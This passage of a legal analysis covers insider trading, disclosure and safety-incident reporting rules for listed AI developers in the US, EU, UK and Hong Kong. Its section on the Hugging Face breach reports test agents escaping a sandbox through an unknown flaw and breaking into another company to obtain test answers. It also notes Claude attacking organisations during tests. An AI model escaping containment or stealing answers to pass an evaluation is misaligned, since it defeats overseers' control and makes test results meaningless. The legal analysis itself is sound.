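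The law here is unsettled. The engineer allegedly lived in Switzerland and used a market outside the United States, so National Law Review's *Keeping Tabs* questions how far the CFTC's authority reaches. It also questions whether breaching a confidentiality policy would be enough for liability when the information has less commercial value than Google's list. In August the Ninth Circuit held that contracts on sports events are not "swaps", a category the CFTC regulates, contradicting an April decision by the Third Circuit (National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Rejects Prediction Markets' Claim That Sports Event Contracts Are "Swaps"*). That ruling may not cover a contract on a model's release, which has a clearer link to business than one on a football score. The SEC may instead have authority over contracts on a single company's finances. Prosecutors can still charge wire fraud, because a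 company's release plans are its property.

### Windows, clearance and preset plans

Most listed companies let staff trade only during a window that opens a day or two after quarterly results and closes a couple of weeks before the next quarter ends. Staff are least likely to know something investors don't during this window because the company has recently published its figures. The window works poorly for safety findings, which can arrive at any time and often have nothing to do with the accounts.

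Companies use event-specific bans to stop named people from trading until a particular matter becomes public. They also use pre-clearance, which requires senior staff to get the legal department's permission before each trade. Pre-clearance only works if the person giving permission knows about the unpublished finding. In 2017, four Equifax executives, including the finance chief, sold about $1.8 million of shares days after the security team spotted an intrusion. The legal department had cleared the trades, and a board committee later concluded that none of the four knew about the breach when they traded. At an AI developer, the lawyer who clears trades needs the same reports as the disclosure committee.

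A preset plan under Rule 10b5-1 lets an employee sell shares even after learning material nonpublic information. The employee must adopt the plan while unaware of any such information, and the plan must set the amount, price and date of the sales, or a formula for them. Since 2023, directors and officers have had to wait to make the first sale until 90 days after adopting the plan or two business days after the company reports results for the quarter in which they adopted it, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. Other employees must wait 30 days. Changing the amount, price or timing counts as adopting a new plan and restarts the wait.

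The SEC added the waiting periods because some executives had adopted trading plans while knowing bad news and sold shares almost immediately. Terren Peizer, chairman of the health company Ontrak, did this in 2021 after learning that its largest customer would probably leave. He avoided losses of more than $12.5 million, and a jury convicted him in 2024.

### Anthropic's terms for its staff

Anthropic requires preset stock sale plans for ordinary employees as well as executives. Most companies usually keep them for top executives and some finance and legal staff, according to Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans*. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that the requirement starts only after employees have had two chances to sell. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, 19 November, and can sell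 another 35% after the company publishes its results early next year. From then on, they may adopt plans only during a five-day window around quarterly results, and many will have to wait 60 days for the first sale instead of the 30 the SEC requires.

Financial Express reports that the prospectus allowed directors, officers, employees and consultants other than the founders to sell up to 316 million shares on the first day. Such early selling is defensible because the company had just published hundreds of pages about itself, which narrowed the gap between what insiders and investors knew. But the permission only lifted a contractual ban. Standard prospectus wording, reproduced in Cooley's *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, keeps released shares subject to the company's insider trading policy, and Rule 10b-5 applies whatever a contract allows. A red-team researcher who knew of a material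 unpublished result on 19 November could not lawfully sell under this permission.

Early sales can also unsettle investors who don't know the sellers' reasons. On 20 November, when only about 6% of Anthropic was trading publicly, its shares fell as much as 10% before the market opened as investors worried about insider selling, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

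MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) CFO Krishna Rao Sells 830,000 Shares of Company Stock* reports that Anthropic's finance chief sold the shares on 27 November at an average of $90.60, for about $75.2 million. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, the SEC filing mentioned no preset trading plan, and a resale prospectus had named Rao as a possible seller. The next trading day, Dario Amodei announced the training delay and the shares closed at $106.45, a price at which Rao would have received about $13 million more. Nobody has alleged wrongdoing. Had the shares fallen on the announcement, people would have asked whether Rao knew of the delay when he sold, and a trading plan adopted months earlier would have been the simplest answer.

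Teresa Greenip, a financial adviser quoted in Mint, thinks preset trading plans could let executives discuss sensitive matters with staff more openly. That would be valuable at an AI lab, where secrecy about a bad result can keep it from the engineers who could fix the problem. But an employee must not know any material unpublished information when adopting a plan, and researchers at a frontier lab nearly always know something about an unreleased model. The 60-day wait before the first sale helps, since the company will often have published the result by then, but it does not make a plan valid if the employee had material unpublished information when adopting it.

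### A result that arrives in an open window

In this example, the invented developer whose shares trade at $200 publishes its annual results on Tuesday 2 February 2027. It uses ordinary trading windows and the SEC's minimum waiting periods.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Who may trade |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 February | The window opens after two full trading days | All staff, with clearance for senior people |
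| Tuesday 16 February | A researcher and the head of safety, an executive officer, adopt preset plans | The same |
| Thursday 18 February | A test finds a problem with a 5% chance of delaying the next model by a quarter | Everyone except the 14 people who know |
| Wednesday 24 February | A repeat test raises the chance to 50%, and the company closes the window | No staff |
| Tuesday 2 March | The company announces a delay after the market closes | No staff |
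| Friday 5 March | The window reopens after two full trading days | All staff, with clearance for senior people |
| Wednesday 17 March | The window closes before the quarter ends | No staff, except under plans |
| Friday 19 March | The researcher's first planned sale can take place | The same |

On 18 February the finding looks immaterial on the numbers alone. The legal department should still ban the 14 from trading, starting that day, because a ban of a few days does them little harm and a court would judge their trades knowing what happened later. Any clearance they already hold lapses. They must also cancel standing orders with their brokers, which are easy to forget and give no protection outside a valid plan.

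If one of the 14 researchers sold 1,000 shares on 19 February and the announcement cut the price by 6%, the sale would avoid a loss of $12,000. The SEC could demand that sum plus a penalty of up to $36,000, and the researcher would probably lose the job.

The researcher's plan should still provide a defence because the researcher adopted it two days before the result. But investigators would ask when the test began, and the plan would offer no defence if the researcher had already seen alarming transcripts on 15 February. The head of safety must wait until after 17 May, 90 days from adoption, to sell. Neither may bring a sale forward after learning of the problem.

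### When the ban itself is news

Employees who receive a special trading ban can infer that the company is hiding something important. Suppose the hypothetical developer has a 2% chance each month of a serious safety problem and a 6% chance of some other secret, such as an acquisition, and imposes a special ban for either. An employee who hears of a ban can then put the chance of a safety problem at about one in four. If the ban covers only the red team and the engineers who build safeguards, an acquisition is an unlikely explanation and the chance of a safety problem is much higher. Anyone who learns who is covered could trade on that inference, and a reporter could publish it.

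Equifax barred only the people it had told about the breach from trading. It did not tell others, including Ying, who guessed that there had been a breach but was not covered by the ban. A company-wide ban would have stopped him, but thousands of employees would have learned that something was wrong, and a leak might have forced Equifax to announce the breach before it was ready.

Companies make a trading ban less revealing by keeping the ban itself confidential and giving no reasons when they refuse clearance. Occasionally closing trading windows for trivial matters would also help, though staff who need to sell would resent it. Anthropic's system should need fewer special bans, because sales under existing plans continue whatever happens. But if the company cancels one of its five-day windows, every employee waiting to adopt a plan will notice.

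## Meeting safety-reporting laws and foreign market rules at the same time

A company that has closed its trading window over an unpublished safety problem may also have to report the problem to a government within days. California, New York and the EU have adopted reporting rules for AI developers. The deadlines under these rules start at different times from the SEC's, and the reports are confidential. Outside the United States, market regulators expect a company to publish price-sensitive news much sooner than the SEC does.

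### Safety reports in California, New York and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

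- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

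Under California's act, a developer does not have to report a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anybody. The act also excludes lost share value from property damage, so even a $100 billion fall in the developer's market value would not by itself make a theft reportable.

New York's version has the same four categories. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours to report after deciding that a critical safety incident has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger, which Form 8-K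 lacks, prevents a company from delaying the deadline by putting off its decision.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice that accompanies the Act sets fixed deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. According to *AI Act Documents*, the developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The five-day category expressly includes the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt.

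The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can rely on it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the reporting periods. Meta refused to sign, so it has to decide for itself what the Act means by "undue delay".

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Confidentiality |
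|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Exempt from the state's public records law |
| RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours from a decision or reasonable belief, or 24 hours as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Exempt from the state's public records law |
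| EU code | Serious incident, including stolen weights and cyberattacks | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from learning of the model's involvement | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Officials must protect confidential information under Article 78 of the Act |

The state reports are short and cover the date, why the event qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether the company was using the model internally. The EU asks for the chain of events, the harm and the company's response, then updates at least every four weeks and a final report analyzing the cause. The Commission published a form for this on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position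 that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but questions whether that will hold in practice.

Penalties differ even more. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These amounts are negligible for a trillion-dollar company. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

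A worrying evaluation result is not by itself a reportable incident under any of these laws, but it reaches the authorities through other disclosures. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send California a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York will require the same. Both states also require these developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, with the results, when they release a new model, and they can include it in the system card. A listed developer therefore cannot omit the subject even if its lawyers would prefer to publish less, although it may redact trade secrets and dangerous details.

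SB 53 and the RAISE Act also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer's statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The state attorney general does not have to show that any investor relied on the statement or lost money. A misleading system card could therefore lead to a state enforcement case as well as a securities case under Rule 10b-5.

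So far, no federal law overrides either act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), dated 29 November, lists the past year's main attempts to do so as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of which is a statute. The pending FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas, including incident reporting. On 19 November, Democrat Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January, so New York's 72-hour rule will probably start on time.

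### The Hugging Face breach

The first big test of these laws came in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the agents involved were its own.

OpenAI had been testing how well agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could hack. Its researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox with no internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools. Vorys' *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Agent Escape and Attempted Intrusion of Hugging Face* (2026) reports no widespread theft of data and no shutdown.

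Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether OpenAI had to report any of this. Both work at the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation. They concluded that the answer under the state laws is "arguably" no. Three of the four categories require actual harm on a scale that did not occur, which leaves deception of the developer. They found each part of that category doubtful:

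- The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could be deception. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the public did not know whether they had tried to hide it.
- The break-in happened during an evaluation, but one designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.
- The incident had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest part to satisfy, because the damage was small and a long way from mass injury.

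The third part is less clear-cut than they suggest. The definition of catastrophic risk lists ways a model could cause a disaster, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both. A regulator could reasonably argue that a model that has done both in a test is more likely to do so again with worse results. The argument about deception is the stronger defence, since escaping a sandbox is not obviously the same as deceiving its developers.

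Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer must know whether its model was deceptive before it knows whether to report, although the report is supposed to help the government find that out. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose a security failure. This rule would plainly have covered the Hugging Face incident. It would also produce many more reports, so they suggest allowing more time for most of them and letting companies combine and anonymise some.

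The EU rules look broader because the code names cyberattacks, but the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's view that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for details in October and plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

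That inquiry includes Anthropic because Claude attacked three organisations during tests. As a listed company, Anthropic must describe material legal proceedings in its annual report, including any it knows a government is considering. If the Commission opens a case before the report comes out in early 2027, a risk factor warning that regulators "could" investigate would repeat Alphabet's mistake of presenting something that had already happened as only a possibility.

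### If either company had been listed

Had Hugging Face been listed, Item 1.05 would have required it to decide whether the intrusion was material. A company that stores other people's models and data depends on their trust, but the intrusion was contained, so the decision could have gone either way. Its announcement on 16 July would have needed to reach investors through a recognised channel. The attacker's identity might also have mattered to investors, since Hugging Face could have sought damages from a wealthy company.

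OpenAI's position would have been harder than Google's after the Gemini intrusions, which endangered systems that belonged almost entirely to other companies. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw to get out of the company's own test environment and, according to Vorys, moved through internal systems until they reached the internet. That looks like an unauthorised occurrence that put OpenAI's own systems at risk, so OpenAI would have had a cybersecurity incident to assess regardless of what happened to Hugging Face.

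Whether the incident was material is a closer question. Its direct cost in July was small. Since then, California has sued OpenAI over the hack, the EU has started asking questions, and the company has postponed its listing. A disclosure committee in July could not have known all this, but under the Basic test it would have had to weigh the chance of a strong reaction to the first known incident of its kind. I expect most lawyers would have advised filing a Form 8-K, even if only under Item 8.01.

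Listing would also have restricted OpenAI before 21 July. Once its executives knew that its agents were responsible, they could not have briefed a fund manager privately, and staff who knew could not have sold OpenAI shares. If Hugging Face had also been listed, those staff could not have bet against its shares either, because OpenAI's investigation was confidential.

### One theft, every deadline

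Suppose a listed developer has signed the EU code and sells its flagship model in California, New York and the EU. On Wednesday 5 May 2027 its security staff discover that someone has copied the model's weights. The company published its quarterly results in late April, so its trading window is open. The disclosure committee judges the theft material on Friday 7 May. On Thursday 20 May the company learns that criminals have used the stolen model to attack machinery at a furniture factory and that two workers were hurt.

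| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline | Effect on private briefings and trading |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 5 May | Security staff discover the theft, and the EU's five days start | Regulation FD bars telling covered recipients unless they agree to confidentiality. People who know may not trade |
| Friday 7 May | The committee judges the theft material, and the four business days for Form 8-K start | The company closes the trading window for all staff |
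| Monday 10 May | First report to the EU AI Office due | No change, because the report is confidential |
| Thursday 13 May | Form 8-K due, and the company files it after the market closes | Executives may discuss the contents of the filing with investors |
| Tuesday 18 May | Two full trading days have passed | The window reopens |
| Thursday 20 May | The company learns of the injuries, and the California and New York deadlines start | Regulation FD and the trading ban apply to the new information, and the window closes |
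| Friday 21 May | Report to the police or another suitable authority due, if more people are in imminent danger | No change |
| Sunday 23 May | Report to New York due | No change |
| Tuesday 25 May | Report to the EU on the factory attack due | No change |
| Wednesday 26 May | Amended Form 8-K due, if the first left the theft's impact open. The company files it after the market closes | Executives may discuss the injuries |
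| Tuesday 1 June | Two full trading days have passed, with a public holiday on 31 May | The window reopens |
| Friday 4 June | Report to California due | None |
| Monday 7 June | First follow-up report to the EU on the theft due | None |

The order in which regulators and investors learn of events changes during the incident. The EU hears of the theft three days before investors do, while California and New York have no right to a report about it for another two weeks. After the injuries, New York hears before investors, and California may hear after them. New York's deadline runs in hours, including weekends, so the developer has to send that report on a Sunday.

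The company could report to all three governments on the first day. That would be simpler, and California and New York would probably welcome an early warning. But both state acts protect the confidentiality of critical safety incident reports, and a voluntary report about a theft that has not yet hurt anyone might not qualify. The company should ask for confidentiality in writing before sending such a report.

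### Why a regulator may hear first

A listed developer can lawfully report to a regulator in confidence several days before it files publicly. This is because Regulation FD's limits on selective disclosure do not cover disclosures to regulators, and US law has no general duty to publish at once. Telling a government agency also does not start the Form 8-K deadline.

Whether the reports stay secret matters as much as who receives them. Investors have long used public records requests to learn what the US Food and Drug Administration knows about drug companies. If they could request incident reports the same way, the fastest funds would learn of a theft before ordinary shareholders. California and New York prevent this by exempting the reports from public records requests. But officials in both states may share the reports with other parts of government, so the number of people who know can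 grow quickly. The STOCK Act covers only federal officials, so a state employee who traded on a report would more likely face a misappropriation case.

None of the safety regulators can postpone a Form 8-K. If the EU AI Office asked the developer to keep the theft quiet during the office's investigation, the developer would still have to file on 13 May, unless the US Attorney General had agreed to a delay. Under both state acts, the duties are in addition to those under other laws, so reporting to one authority does not excuse the developer from reporting to another.

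A confidential report can still cause trouble later because it is a dated record of what the company knew. If the company told New York on 23 May that its stolen model had injured people, its executives could hardly tell investors on 24 May that they knew of no harm. A company that reports a critical safety incident to a state but treats it as immaterial to investors will also need a good explanation. It may have one, because injuries to two workers, though tragic, may cost a company of Alphabet's size very little.

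SB 53 also protects some of the people who might question that explanation. A developer may not punish an employee responsible for managing critical safety risks for telling a federal authority or a superior that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The term "federal authority" may include CAISI, although the whistleblower laws on shareholder fraud probably don't protect reports to it. The term does not include METR or the press.

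### Publishing as soon as possible in the EU and UK

Unlike US law, the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires a company by default to publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, not public, and likely to have a significant effect on the share price if published. The UK kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU. Under either version, the developer in the example would have to announce the theft within hours or a day or two of 5 May, perhaps in a short holding statement, instead of on 13 May.

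The company may delay publication on its own responsibility if immediate publication is likely to harm its legitimate interests, it can keep the information confidential, and the delay does not mislead the public. The EU has recently replaced the last condition with a more specific requirement that the withheld information not contrast with the company's latest public statement on the same subject. A company that delays must tell the market regulator about the delay once it has published.

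A developer whose model weights are stolen has a good case for delaying disclosure if it needs a few days to close the security hole the thief used. But it cannot delay in the EU if it recently assured the public that its weights were secure. US law punishes misleading safety claims after the fact. Under the EU rule, a claim that was accurate when made but is now out of date can also remove the company's right to delay.

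Tests that stretch over weeks raise a different problem. In 2012 the EU's highest court held that an intermediate step in a long process can itself be inside information, so a company might have to publish before it had decided anything. The case concerned Daimler, whose chief executive, Jürgen Schrempp, told the chairman in May 2005 that he was thinking of leaving early. Daimler announced his departure in late July, and the shares jumped. Markus Geltl, an investor who had sold shortly before, sued.

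Since 5 June 2026, EU companies no longer have to publish the intermediate steps of a protracted process, provided they keep those steps confidential. They must publish only the final event, as soon as possible after it happens. If a series of tests leads an AI developer's board to postpone a model, the board's decision is probably the final event, and the developer does not have to announce each alarming result before it. Anyone who trades on those results still commits insider dealing. The change does not help a developer whose model weights are stolen, because the theft is complete when the thief has the files, even if the investigation takes months. The UK has not adopted the EU's amendment, so a company with securities listed in both places would have to consider publishing each significant step in London.

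These publication duties apply to companies that requested or approved the trading of their securities in the EU or UK. The biggest developers have their main listings in New York or Hong Kong. Their shares often trade on German exchanges too, but usually without a request from the company, and such trading does not create a duty to publish. A developer that lists bonds on a European exchange does have that duty.

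### Sharing a result with the UK AISI

The European ban on unlawful disclosure applies more widely than the duty to publish. It covers anyone who holds inside information about securities that trade on a European market, even if the company never asked for them to trade there. An American developer that sends an unpublished result to the UK AISI may therefore need to comply with the ban.

Regulation FD lets a company share inside information privately with anyone outside the groups the rule lists, whereas the Market Abuse Regulations forbid sharing it with anyone except in the normal exercise of an employment, a profession or duties. The EU's court interpreted that exception in 2005 in a Danish case. An employee representative on the board of the bank RealDanmark had told the head of his trade union about a planned merger, and the news reached a colleague who bought shares. The court held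 that the exception applies only if the disclosure is closely linked to the person's duties and strictly necessary for them.

Sending a test result to the AISI should fall within the exception. The institute's job is to test models before release, the developer's safety staff routinely work with it, and it cannot assess a safeguard without seeing how the safeguard performs. But the exception covers only what the testers need, and they seldom need the planned release date or a sales forecast. The developer should send results to named people, leave out commercial information and keep a record of who received what.

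A confidentiality agreement is also necessary. If a company subject to the publication duty discloses inside information to an outsider in the normal course of its work, it must publish the information at the same time unless the outsider owes a duty of confidentiality. The AISI's officials could then pass the result to CAISI for joint testing only if doing so was also a normal and necessary part of their work and their agreement with the developer allowed it.

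Some kinds of safety sharing are riskier in London or Frankfurt than in America. Regulation FD doesn't stop an executive from giving an unpublished result to a curious academic who owns no shares, but an executive in London or Frankfurt would have to explain why the academic needed it. Warning a rival about a shared weakness is easier to defend there, because the rival can't repair its model without knowing about the flaw.

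### Hong Kong's inside information rules

Two specialist AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026. Zhipu makes the GLM models and trades as Knowledge Atlas Technology. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which build large models alongside much bigger businesses, have been listed there for years.

Under Part XIVA of the Securities and Futures Ordinance, all five must publish inside information "as soon as reasonably practicable" after it comes to their knowledge. A company has that knowledge once a director, senior manager or other officer knows the information, or reasonably should have known it from doing their job, and a reasonable officer would consider it inside information. If a head of safety has seen evidence of a theft, the company probably cannot excuse a delay by saying that its lawyers had not yet heard.

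Hong Kong allows fewer reasons for delaying disclosure than the EU or UK. A company can wait if a Hong Kong law or court order forbids publication. It can also wait if it keeps the information confidential and the information is a trade secret or concerns an incomplete proposal or negotiation. There is no general exception for legitimate interests. The weights of an unreleased model are surely a trade secret, and detailed test results about it perhaps are too. The theft of those weights is much harder to describe as a trade secret, so Zhipu or MiniMax would have to announce a material theft quickly, even before fixing the vulnerability, though they could leave out the technical details.

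A mainland Chinese secrecy law is not a Hong Kong law, so a company that Beijing has ordered to stay silent cannot rely on the first exception. It has to ask the Securities and Futures Commission, Hong Kong's market regulator, for a waiver, which the regulator can grant when publication would break the law elsewhere. A company that fails to publish can be fined up to HK$8 million (about US$1 million), and so can its directors.

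Alibaba and Baidu also have shares listed in New York, but the SEC treats them as foreign private issuers, so they are exempt from Regulation FD and do not file Form 8-K. They use Form 6-K to give American investors material news that they have published at home or sent to another exchange. If hackers stole the weights of an Alibaba model, Form 8-K's four-business-day deadline would not apply, and when American investors received the news would depend on when Alibaba announced it in Hong Kong.
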